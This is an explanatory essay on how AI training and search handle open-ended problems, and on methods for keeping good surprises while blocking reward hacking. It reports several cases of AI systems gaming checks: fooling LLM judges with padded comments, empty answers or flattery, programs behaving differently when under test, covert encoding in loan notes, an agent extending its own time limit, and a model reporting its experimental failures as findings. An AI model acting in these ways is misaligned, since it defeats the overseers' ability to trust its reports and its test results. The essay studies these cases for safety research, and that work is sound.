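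Buckmaster and Alpöge answered that question in November, showing that a singularity can form with no outside force. They also worked with Matei Coiculescu on the corresponding result for the Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the new results in order of how "digested" they are. The Euler result comes first because it has both a human-readable proof and one checked in Lean.

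Understanding a proof can take much longer than verifying it. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised that one of their September papers was "AI slop". Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians were saying they had learned little from its solution, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. The result also has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. Much of its value therefore depends on what people can learn from the proof.

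One sign of that value, which no proof checker can measure, is whether a method solves other problems. The original proof of problem 1196 was poorly written, and an expert had to work out what it meant. Once mathematicians had extracted the random walk, Alexeev and colleagues used versions of it to prove a second 1966 conjecture and a corrected form of another that many had seen as unifying the field. They also found a shorter proof that the prime numbers have the largest sum of any primitive set. A second autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved the other 1966 conjecture, while people supplied the main ideas for the shorter proof and reviewed all the final versions. Tao still thought it too early to judge the method's long-term significance.

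## Why are problems without a checkable answer harder?

Open-ended problems have no fixed answer and no dependable verifier. Choosing what to research is one example, because a program can check a theorem's proof but can't confirm that the theorem was worth proving. Other examples are writing a good story and designing a chart that readers will understand at a glance. AI systems do produce such work, but training and search have much less to guide them than in Go or number theory.

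Suppose a research team wants to make language models more honest. Nobody may know for years whether the team chose a good project, and experts may disagree even then, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner as soon as a game ends. The goal is also likely to change. A month in, the team may realise that "honesty" covers several behaviours and that the one they planned to study matters least. Progress is also hard to measure. FunSearch could score even a mediocre program by the size of the cap set it produced, but a research project that is close to succeeding can look just like one that is making no progress. Feedback is slow too. A team that finishes a project every three months gets four results a year, while AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of finished games.

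### When the goal misleads the search

One response is to reward anything that seems to bring the goal closer. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that this often backfires when the goal is ambitious, because the steps that lead to it may look nothing like it. One of their examples is the vacuum tube, which engineers developed for radios and telephones before early electronic computers came to depend on it. Anyone who had funded inventions for resembling a computer would have passed it over.

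In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested the argument with a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary search adjusted the small neural network that steered the robot. One version of the search scored each network by how close to the exit the robot finished. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends lay close to the exit, and the real route first led away from it. A network that steered the robot into a dead end scored well, and small changes that sent the robot towards the real route lowered the score.

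The other version, novelty search, ignored the exit and repeated these steps:

1. Run each network and record a description of its behaviour, in this case the place where the robot finished.
2. Calculate how new that behaviour is by comparing it with the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. Produce the next generation from the networks with the newest behaviour.
4. Add the behaviours that are new enough to the archive, so that the search has no reason to return to them.

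The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

If k is 3 and the nearest earlier finishing places are 1, 2 and 3 steps away, the novelty is 2. If they are 20, 25 and 30 steps away, the novelty is 25, and the search favours that network even if its robot finished further from the exit.

One search rewarded networks for steering a robot close to the maze's exit, and the other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing in new places. Both always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the other search about 56,000. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the other search in 3. A robot that keeps hitting the same walls keeps finishing in the same places, so rewarding new finishing places favours networks that can steer.

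The experiment favoured novelty search. Lehman and Stanley chose a maze that would mislead the other method, and describing behaviour by where the robot finishes works very well for this task, because there are a limited number of places to finish and the exit is one of them. When they opened the outer wall, the robot could always finish somewhere new outside, so novelty search rarely found the exit. The method therefore still depends on a person's idea of which differences matter.

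A fixed goal also does not always mislead. AlphaGo Zero had the same goal throughout training and still found unfamiliar strategies, because self-play gave it opponents of suitable strength at every stage. Lehman and Stanley's argument is most convincing for problems that lack such intermediate challenges, as research problems often do.

### Watching the flowers

Novelty is a proxy too, and an agent can exploit it. Dharna and colleagues describe an RL agent that Whidden trained to play the video game Pokémon Red. Rewards such as badges come only after tens of thousands of actions, so Whidden added a reward for seeing new things. The program stored small copies of earlier screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed from all of them by more than a set amount.

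At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room. It then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Random combinations of these animations kept producing screens that counted as new, so standing there earned more reward than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty until the animations no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

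The repair was easy because anyone watching could see that the agent was not exploring. A system that searched for new research ideas could similarly get stuck on endless small variations of one idea, and a person would find that much harder to notice. Dharna and colleagues also point out that giving the agent a more abstract view of the game might only move the problem, since the agent could then find a more abstract source of endless novelty.

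### Keeping many kinds of solution

Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with a score. The best known, MAP-Elites, starts with a person choosing a few features of behaviour and dividing their possible values into a grid. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a solution from a filled cell at random and change it slightly.
2. Measure the new solution's features, which determine its cell, and its score.
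3. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there.

A poor solution survives as long as nothing similar beats it, so it can still serve as a step towards something better. The result is a collection of different solutions, which can be useful in itself. In 2015, Cully and colleagues used such a collection to help a damaged six-legged robot find a working gait in under two minutes.

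The humanoid that travelled on its hips came from a method of this family. Batra and colleagues wanted as many different gaits as possible, and the features they used were the shares of time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that values near zero were impossible because a walking robot has to put its feet down, but the hip-gliding gait filled that part of the grid. Nothing would have steered a search for good walking alone toward it. The gait is useless for walking, but it corrected the researchers' belief about what the robot's body could do.

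### When the judge is another model

Software can easily measure how long a foot touches the ground, but measuring whether an essay is insightful or a puzzle is original is much harder, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Unlike with a proof checker, the text being evaluated can change how the model evaluates it.

ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, is a simple example. Pourcel and colleagues wanted puzzles that covered every combination of ten skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. One language model wrote each puzzle and its solution. After a program had checked that the solution worked, a second model labelled the puzzle with the skills it required. The label determined the puzzle's cell in a MAP-Elites grid.

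In one experiment, Pourcel and colleagues started the grid with only three puzzles. The first model began to list impressive skills in comments at the top of its code, but the code itself was simple and unrelated to them. The labelling model repeated the skills listed in the comments, so most of the grid filled up and the system appeared to be producing a wide variety of sophisticated puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

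Hiding the comments worked because they were separate from what was being judged. The same fix wasn't possible in Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe responses. A second model, the judge, estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that some of these prompts were so strange that the judge labelled safe responses unsafe, and the collection filled with prompts that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compared two responses instead of scoring one, and this judge was harder to fool.

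Selection alone exposed the judge's mistakes, as it did with FunSearch's evaluators. RL can make such mistakes far more common. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The model being trained ended up writing little more than openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", because the judge often accepted them. Some judges even accepted a lone colon. These judges were given the correct answer, which a judge of open-ended work does not have.

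The GRPO formula shows how quickly a wrongly rewarded answer can spread. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven are genuine attempts that fail and get a reward of 0, and one is an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts and gives a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The empty answer therefore gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each genuine attempt gets about −0.4, so training makes empty answers more likely.

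Developers often replace a single score with a rubric, a list of separate criteria that the judge checks one by one. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) used thousands of rubrics to train a model on writing and other open-ended tasks. The model learned to raise its scores by complimenting the user's question and praising its own answer. After the team added a rubric that penalised both habits, training improved results on open-ended benchmarks. Training with an imperfect judge can therefore still improve a model, but the team had to notice these habits before it could penalise them.

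### Testing judgement about research

A test of whether models have good judgement about research needs a stand-in for the right answer. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. According to Anthropic, which ran the project, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and researchers scored them in sets of three. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The benchmark keeps only 92 pairs of proposals, chosen using the scores that researchers felt strongly confident about.

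According to *TASTE*'s summary, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. Guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done little better than chance. When Wang (2026) reran the test in November on three newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These models were much better at mathematics and programming than Claude Fable 5's predecessors, but that doesn't seem to have helped them predict the researchers' preferences.

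Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so agreement with experts is not quite the same as good judgement. The experts' 77% also comes from pairs selected for agreement, so experts would probably agree less often on ordinary proposals.

Other benchmarks use different stand-ins. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses how fast a paper gains citations, which rewards fashionable topics as well as good ones. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real proposals, with labels derived from reviewers' judgements, to test whether models can recognise unsound methods in advance.

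*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the ideas that AI agents propose with the research that people went on to publish. It warns that a proposal that matches none of this research might be a good direction that people neglected. Experts therefore compared unmatched AI proposals with unmatched human papers, without knowing the source of each idea. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The human papers had an advantage because someone had already carried them out, but the result still makes it less likely that the AI proposals merely reflected different tastes.

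### Judgement with a score to aim at

Models do much better when they can measure their progress on a problem someone else has chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested described each experiment, a fixed coding agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the score, and the model then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

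Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours and the expert took 40, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

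This measures speed more than quality. The quality of the leading models' final results, regardless of how long they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

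Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. A few changed one of the parts, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result doesn't show that models can't invent anything. Combining known ideas may have been the sensible approach with 40 hours of computing and a clear score.

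In the most informative experiment for open-ended work, the researchers hid the score on four tasks. They told the models that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and removed the examples the models had used to measure progress.

| Model | Compute multiplier, score visible | Compute multiplier, score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

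Both models lost at least half their efficiency, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt the hidden version, so these figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people in the same position. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on some training data it had set aside, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

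### Work that people actually need

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models tried 11 tasks. Staff marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

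The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Like Fable 5.1 when it neglected repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra did not check whether its result came from the thing under study or from the experiment itself.

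A second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor judges of such work.

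One model can beat experts at designing experiments in TasteVal, while other models can't reliably choose between two proposals in TASTE. TasteVal gives the model the problem, a quick score and dozens of chances to correct a mistake. TASTE provides none of these, and models have to predict what experts would think without finding out whether they were right. Epoch's tasks fall in between, with a clear assignment but no score along the way. The tests also differ in models and subject matter, so the missing score can't explain all of the difference in results, but TasteVal's hidden-score experiment suggests that it matters a good deal.

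### What happens to the ideas

Judging an idea before anyone tries it takes little effort, but the judgement may change once someone does. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes a Stanford study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote machine-learning proposals on seven topics. The proposals were competitive with those from human researchers, but the model was less convincing when it evaluated proposals.

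In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out, from either an expert or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the AI ideas lost their earlier lead. The sample was small and the model is now old. Still, the random assignment makes this good evidence that a proposal's appeal can be a poor proxy for its value, and perhaps a worse one for AI proposals than for human ones.

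The AI Scientist, introduced in 2024, automates the whole research process by proposing ideas, running machine-learning experiments and writing papers about them. Dharna and colleagues, two of whom helped build it, note that one of its papers has passed peer review at a workshop. That paper was one of three the team submitted from a later version of the system, and workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conferences do.

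Beel and colleagues (2025) independently evaluated the first version and were much less favourable. Five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system classed well-known techniques as new. Its developers had also seen it edit the code to extend a time limit. These findings all concern early versions. Newer models write much better code, but that wouldn't necessarily make the system better at recognising a new idea. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, still answers no, based on early evidence from a newer test.

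### The same answer from different models

A checkable problem needs only one successful attempt, so it matters little if the other attempts resemble each other. In open-ended work, people often want variety as well. Si and colleagues found little variety in their first study, where only about 200 of 4,000 generated research ideas were distinct.

Different models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Using several models therefore doesn't guarantee several points of view, and a panel of model judges may also share the same preferences.

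Training against a judge can make this worse. Dharna and colleagues retell an early case at OpenAI in which a team accidentally overtrained a language model to produce text with positive sentiment. The model steered every story it continued to a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggested that the judge was more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the safest ending for any story. Each wedding story might be fine on its own, and a judge that scores stories one at a time can't detect that they are all alike.

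### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. If RL works best where a program can check the answer, we would expect such a gap. The recent proofs and the poor results on TASTE fit this view well.

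Others think that judgement is improving and that developers can train it. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, treats TasteVal as a sign that models are acquiring the creative intuitions of good researchers. Clark now thinks it more likely that in 2027 AI systems will become able to improve themselves without people. TasteVal only weakly supports the creative part of that claim, because it does not measure how models choose problems and does not yet measure invention.

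There is better evidence that some parts of judgement can improve. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions. Since 2023, models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. These predictions can eventually be checked against measured results, so developers could train on them directly. Models are also improving at open-ended work outside research. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the completion rate on a set of real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, with a second agent criticising drafts.

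Both views allow for progress on open-ended work, but they disagree about whether it keeps pace with progress on checkable work. TasteVal's hidden-score experiment is one of the few direct comparisons. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold with the score visible and about ninefold with it hidden. On those four tasks, then, hiding the score reduced the multiplier by a roughly constant factor. But someone had still chosen the problem and knew how to score the result. TASTE is the best available comparison for choosing the problem itself, and the newer models did no better on it than the older ones.

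## How can designers keep good surprises and reject exploits?

A designer could block most exploits by forbidding anything an expert would not have done, but this would also block good surprises. For the tokamak, a rule to use each coil only for its usual purpose would have blocked both the harmful strategy and the promising mixture of coils. The team instead removed only the coils that caused the problem. This preserved much more novelty, but the team did it only after the controller had run on the real machine.

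Dharna and colleagues want systems that can "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions". They doubt that retraining a model after each new exploit will achieve this, because the model may still find weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

### Checks that training never sees

An exploit fits one particular score, so it often fails a different test of the same goal. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write test cases for programming problems, then write programs to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

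A held-out check like this rejects almost no solutions for being novel, because it judges what a program does and not how it works. But it becomes less reliable if designers repeatedly use it to decide which models to keep, because this selects for models that pass the check even if the check never affects the reward. Suppose 99% of training runs on a hard task produce an exploit and 1% produce a real solution. The check catches 90% of exploits and accepts every real solution. A designer who trains and checks a single model has a 9.9% chance of accepting an exploit, but the chance of ending up with an exploit rises to 91% if the designer keeps training new models until one passes.

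Dharna and colleagues retell an extreme case from 2001, in which Wilke and colleagues studied computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. To block any mutation that made copying faster, the researchers ran each mutant in a separate test environment and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the surviving programs stopped copying when they received the test's particular inputs and resumed outside the test.

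Tests can become less reliable with repeated use. Designers can reduce this problem by writing new tests after each failure and saving one check for a single final use. A proof checker stays reliable however often designers use it because it accepts no invalid proofs, but they still have to state the right theorem.

### Training models that disagree

A held-out check can't help if its examples contain the same ambiguity as the training data. In that case, designers can train several models that fit the data in different ways and then choose the one that does what they intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method for this called DivDis. For example, if every bird in the training data is in the countryside and every car is in a city, one model could recognise shapes and another backgrounds. A single labelled photograph of a bird in a street would show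 which model to keep.

DivDis needs unlabelled examples from the new setting, such as photographs of birds and cars in both places. It trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head has to predict the training labels correctly, while a penalty makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples as independent as possible. For two heads with predictions y₁ and y₂, the penalty is

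KL(p(y₁, y₂) ‖ p(y₁)p(y₂))

which is zero when knowing one prediction reveals nothing about the other. Rewarding plain disagreement would work less well, because a head could disagree every time by reversing the other's answers, and it would then be using the same feature. After training, a person labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the designers keep the more accurate head.

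Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photographs. In the training set, every waterbird was over water and every landbird was over land. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels, while an ordinary pair of separately trained models scored 34.8%. Training more copies is therefore not enough, because they tend to rely on the same easy feature. On a set of celebrity photographs, though, DivDis reached only 55%. An existing method scored 81% on the same photographs when the researchers could tune it using labels for the misleading feature, and 41% when they couldn't.

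Teney and colleagues make models differ in another way. They calculate how sensitive each model's output is to small changes in each part of the image, and penalise models with similar sensitivities. At first, many models met this requirement by relying on a few isolated pixels, so the team added a second penalty to favour the kinds of variation found in natural images.

The test images each combined four pictures, any of which was enough to predict the training label. Models trained the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four, and averaged 62.5% accuracy across tests in which only one picture still predicted the label. The best models from the new method averaged 85.4%, almost the same as models trained directly on the test conditions. On images of tissue from a new hospital, the method raised tumour-detection accuracy from 68.4% to 82.5%.

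These figures hold only if someone always picks the best model for the new setting. Teney and colleagues found that labels for about 1% of the new hospital's images would be enough to choose well. The images have to come from the hospital where the model will be used, because the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another.

Training for disagreement can reveal useful features that ordinary training misses, so it may increase novelty. Its main drawback is that it needs extra information. These experiments all involve classifying images or answering simple questions about them, where a label identifies the correct answer. It would be harder to choose between two research strategies or two ways of running a reactor.

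### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers may not know which new situations to collect examples from. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. The method assumes that designers usually choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. It then uses Bayes' rule:

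P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w)) / Z(w)

Here w is a possible true reward, and P(w) is its probability before the robot considers the stated reward. V(w) measures how good the behaviour produced by the stated reward would be in the training environment if w were true. The constant β is higher for a more skilful designer, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other rewards would have done if the designer had stated them.

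Suppose the designer can either penalise grass, so that the robot takes a dirt path, or ignore it, so that the robot crosses the lawn. If she wants to protect the lawn, taking the path is worth 1 and crossing the lawn 0. If she only wants speed, the values are reversed. With β = 2, she penalises grass with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, if she wants to protect the lawn, and 12% if she only wants speed. A robot that initially considers both goals equally likely and is given a penalty on grass should therefore be 88% sure that she wants to protect the lawn.

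Now suppose the robot meets lava, which wasn't on the training map. A penalty for lava would have made no difference on that map, so a designer who thinks lava is dangerous is as likely to leave out the penalty as one who doesn't. The stated reward is therefore no evidence of whether the designer wants the robot to avoid lava.

The next table uses the rewards from one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments: 1 for the target, 0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass. The routes and the three possible values for lava are invented. The short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses two of dirt and two of grass.

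| True value of lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally gives lava a value of 0 and crosses it. If the three values are equally likely, a robot that maximises the average crosses it too. Uncertainty changes the decision only if the robot is also cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which is the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other forms of caution, such as comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar reference point.

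In simulated worlds, this robot avoided lava much more often than one that followed the stated reward literally. It also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors had always agreed in training but later disagreed, by going to a target that both sensors recognised. The method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled it as a target.

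The cautious robot also misses good surprises. If the unfamiliar square is worth 2, as in the table's third row, the robot gives up 2.4 points by going round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold", and suggest using its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

Inverse reward design also depends on the stated reward having worked in training. The tokamak's reward failed there, because the coils were already available in the simulator and the reward favoured using them in the harmful way. The method would probably have treated that strategy as evidence of what the designers wanted.

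### Staying close to a reference model

Designers can also limit how far training moves a model from behaviour they already trust. With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference model, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective gives each output x a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ)

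where p₀(x) is the reference model's probability and r(x) is the reward. A higher reward makes an output more likely, but a rare output starts from a lower base.

In this invented example, a novel solution and an exploit both earn a reward of 5, while ordinary answers earn 0.

| Output | Reference model | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 98.9% | 38% | 97% |
| Novel solution | 1% | 57% | 2.7% |
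| Exploit | 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.27% |

The strong penalty keeps the exploit rare, but it makes the novel solution rare too. The novel solution is ten times as likely as the exploit in every column because the two have the same reward, so changing the penalty's strength doesn't change their ratio. The designer is protected because the reference model rarely produces the exploit, but that isn't enough if the exploit scores much higher. With a reward of 10, the exploit would make up about 90% of outputs at λ = 1.

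Measurements on language models are also discouraging. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing distance from the starting model improved the proxy score at a given distance, but not the gold score. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, models allowed to diverge less relied more on simple features such as answer length. Staying close to the starting model may therefore limit a model to crude ways of raising its score. Correcting for length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

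### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser strictly limits how much more likely any action can become. Taylor proposed it as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth.

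The guarantee follows in two steps. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If every action a has some hidden cost c(a), which is never negative, then

expected cost of the quantiliser = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D

where D and Q are the probabilities before and after the selection. With q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution.

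Suppose that one in 10,000 of a trader's possible plans would crash the stock market and do $1 billion of damage, so the trader's expected hidden cost is $100,000. If crashing the market is also the most profitable plan, a system that maximises profit will always choose it. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses it at most once in 1,000 times, so its expected hidden cost is at most $1 million. The bound holds even if nobody has thought of a market crash, but it is useful only if the trusted distribution is already fairly safe.

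The same limit applies to good ideas such as move 37, which a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. If the trusted distribution were human play, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would play that move at most once in 1,000 games that reached the same position. It could play the move every time only if q were 1/10,000, which would raise the bound on hidden harm from 10 times that of human play to 10,000 times. Picking the best of n answers has a similar trade-off, because it makes any single answer at most n times as likely.

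Taylor also proved that quantilisers are optimal in one sense. If designers know only the average hidden cost under the trusted distribution, all of that cost could fall on the action whose probability the system has raised most relative to that distribution. For a given limit on that increase, the quantiliser gets the highest proxy score. However, Taylor found that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, partly because the increases in probability multiply. If a system quantilises three successive choices separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but whole plans are harder to sample and rank.

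*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simple control tasks and games with faulty rewards. In all three, quantilisers did better than agents trained to maximise the proxy. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop forward. On this task, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations. In the other two, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee covered only one task, and that wasn't the one where quantilisers did best. The experiments are stronger evidence that quantilising beats maximising a bad proxy than that it beats imitation.

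### Rewarding plans that people can follow

A quantiliser restricts actions by how unusual they are. Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), instead restricts which consequences can reinforce an action. Ordinary RL strengthens an early action if it leads to reward later, even when nobody understands why it does. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

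where approval is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. This is like setting the discount factor γ to zero and letting the overseer supply all the foresight.

In the programming task, suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, and that the program written next earns an average of 1 point with easy tests but 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary RL adds the points from both steps, so it favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.6. Under MONA, the program's points don't count towards the first step, so slightly more approval for thorough tests is enough to favour them. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward than the one trained with ordinary RL, but did much better on the held-out tests.

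The method also worked in two other settings. In one, a model reviewing loan applications could secretly encode the applicant's nationality in its notes and use it in its final decision. In the other, an agent in a small grid world could block a camera and collect the same reward twice. The overseer didn't have to detect these tricks. The method worked well even with fairly noisy approval, but multi-step reward hacking could return when approval depended on what actually happened after an action.

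MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as flattering a user. It also discourages many novel strategies, because a strategy whose benefits come only later has to look promising to the overseer at each step. Move 37 looked like a mistake to many experts, so human approval would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of novelty for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. In January 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, because the possible harm was still limited.

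### Asking for the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting tries to change what a model learns from flawed examples without changing the search for solutions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming answers that passed the visible test by cheating. They added an instruction to each question asking for code that would pass only that test, but kept the answers the same. When they removed the instruction after training, the model cheated less than one trained on the original questions, probably because the instruction already accounted for the cheating, so training did less to change how the model behaved without it.

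Every training example in this experiment was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It had apparently still learned to follow the format and write valid code. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt alone was not enough. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

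Wording can matter a great deal. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, so designers can use this to choose between them. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often fail to bring out any harmful behaviour, possibly because the model refuses the request.

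Some prompts can also bring the unwanted behaviour back. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but "You are evil" easily brought out the harmful behaviour, and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. Wichers and colleagues tested only training on fixed examples. For RL, they propose leaving the instruction out while the model generates its attempts and adding it only when training on them, because an instruction to cheat could also change which attempts the model makes.

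Inoculation has little direct effect on novelty, but designers must describe the exploit in advance, just as they must to forbid it in a user's instructions. "Pass only the visible tests" covers many kinds of cheating that nobody has listed, but the tokamak strategy would have been much harder to describe before anyone had seen it. "Use coils in unconventional ways" would have covered both that strategy and the mixture of coils that the team wanted to keep.
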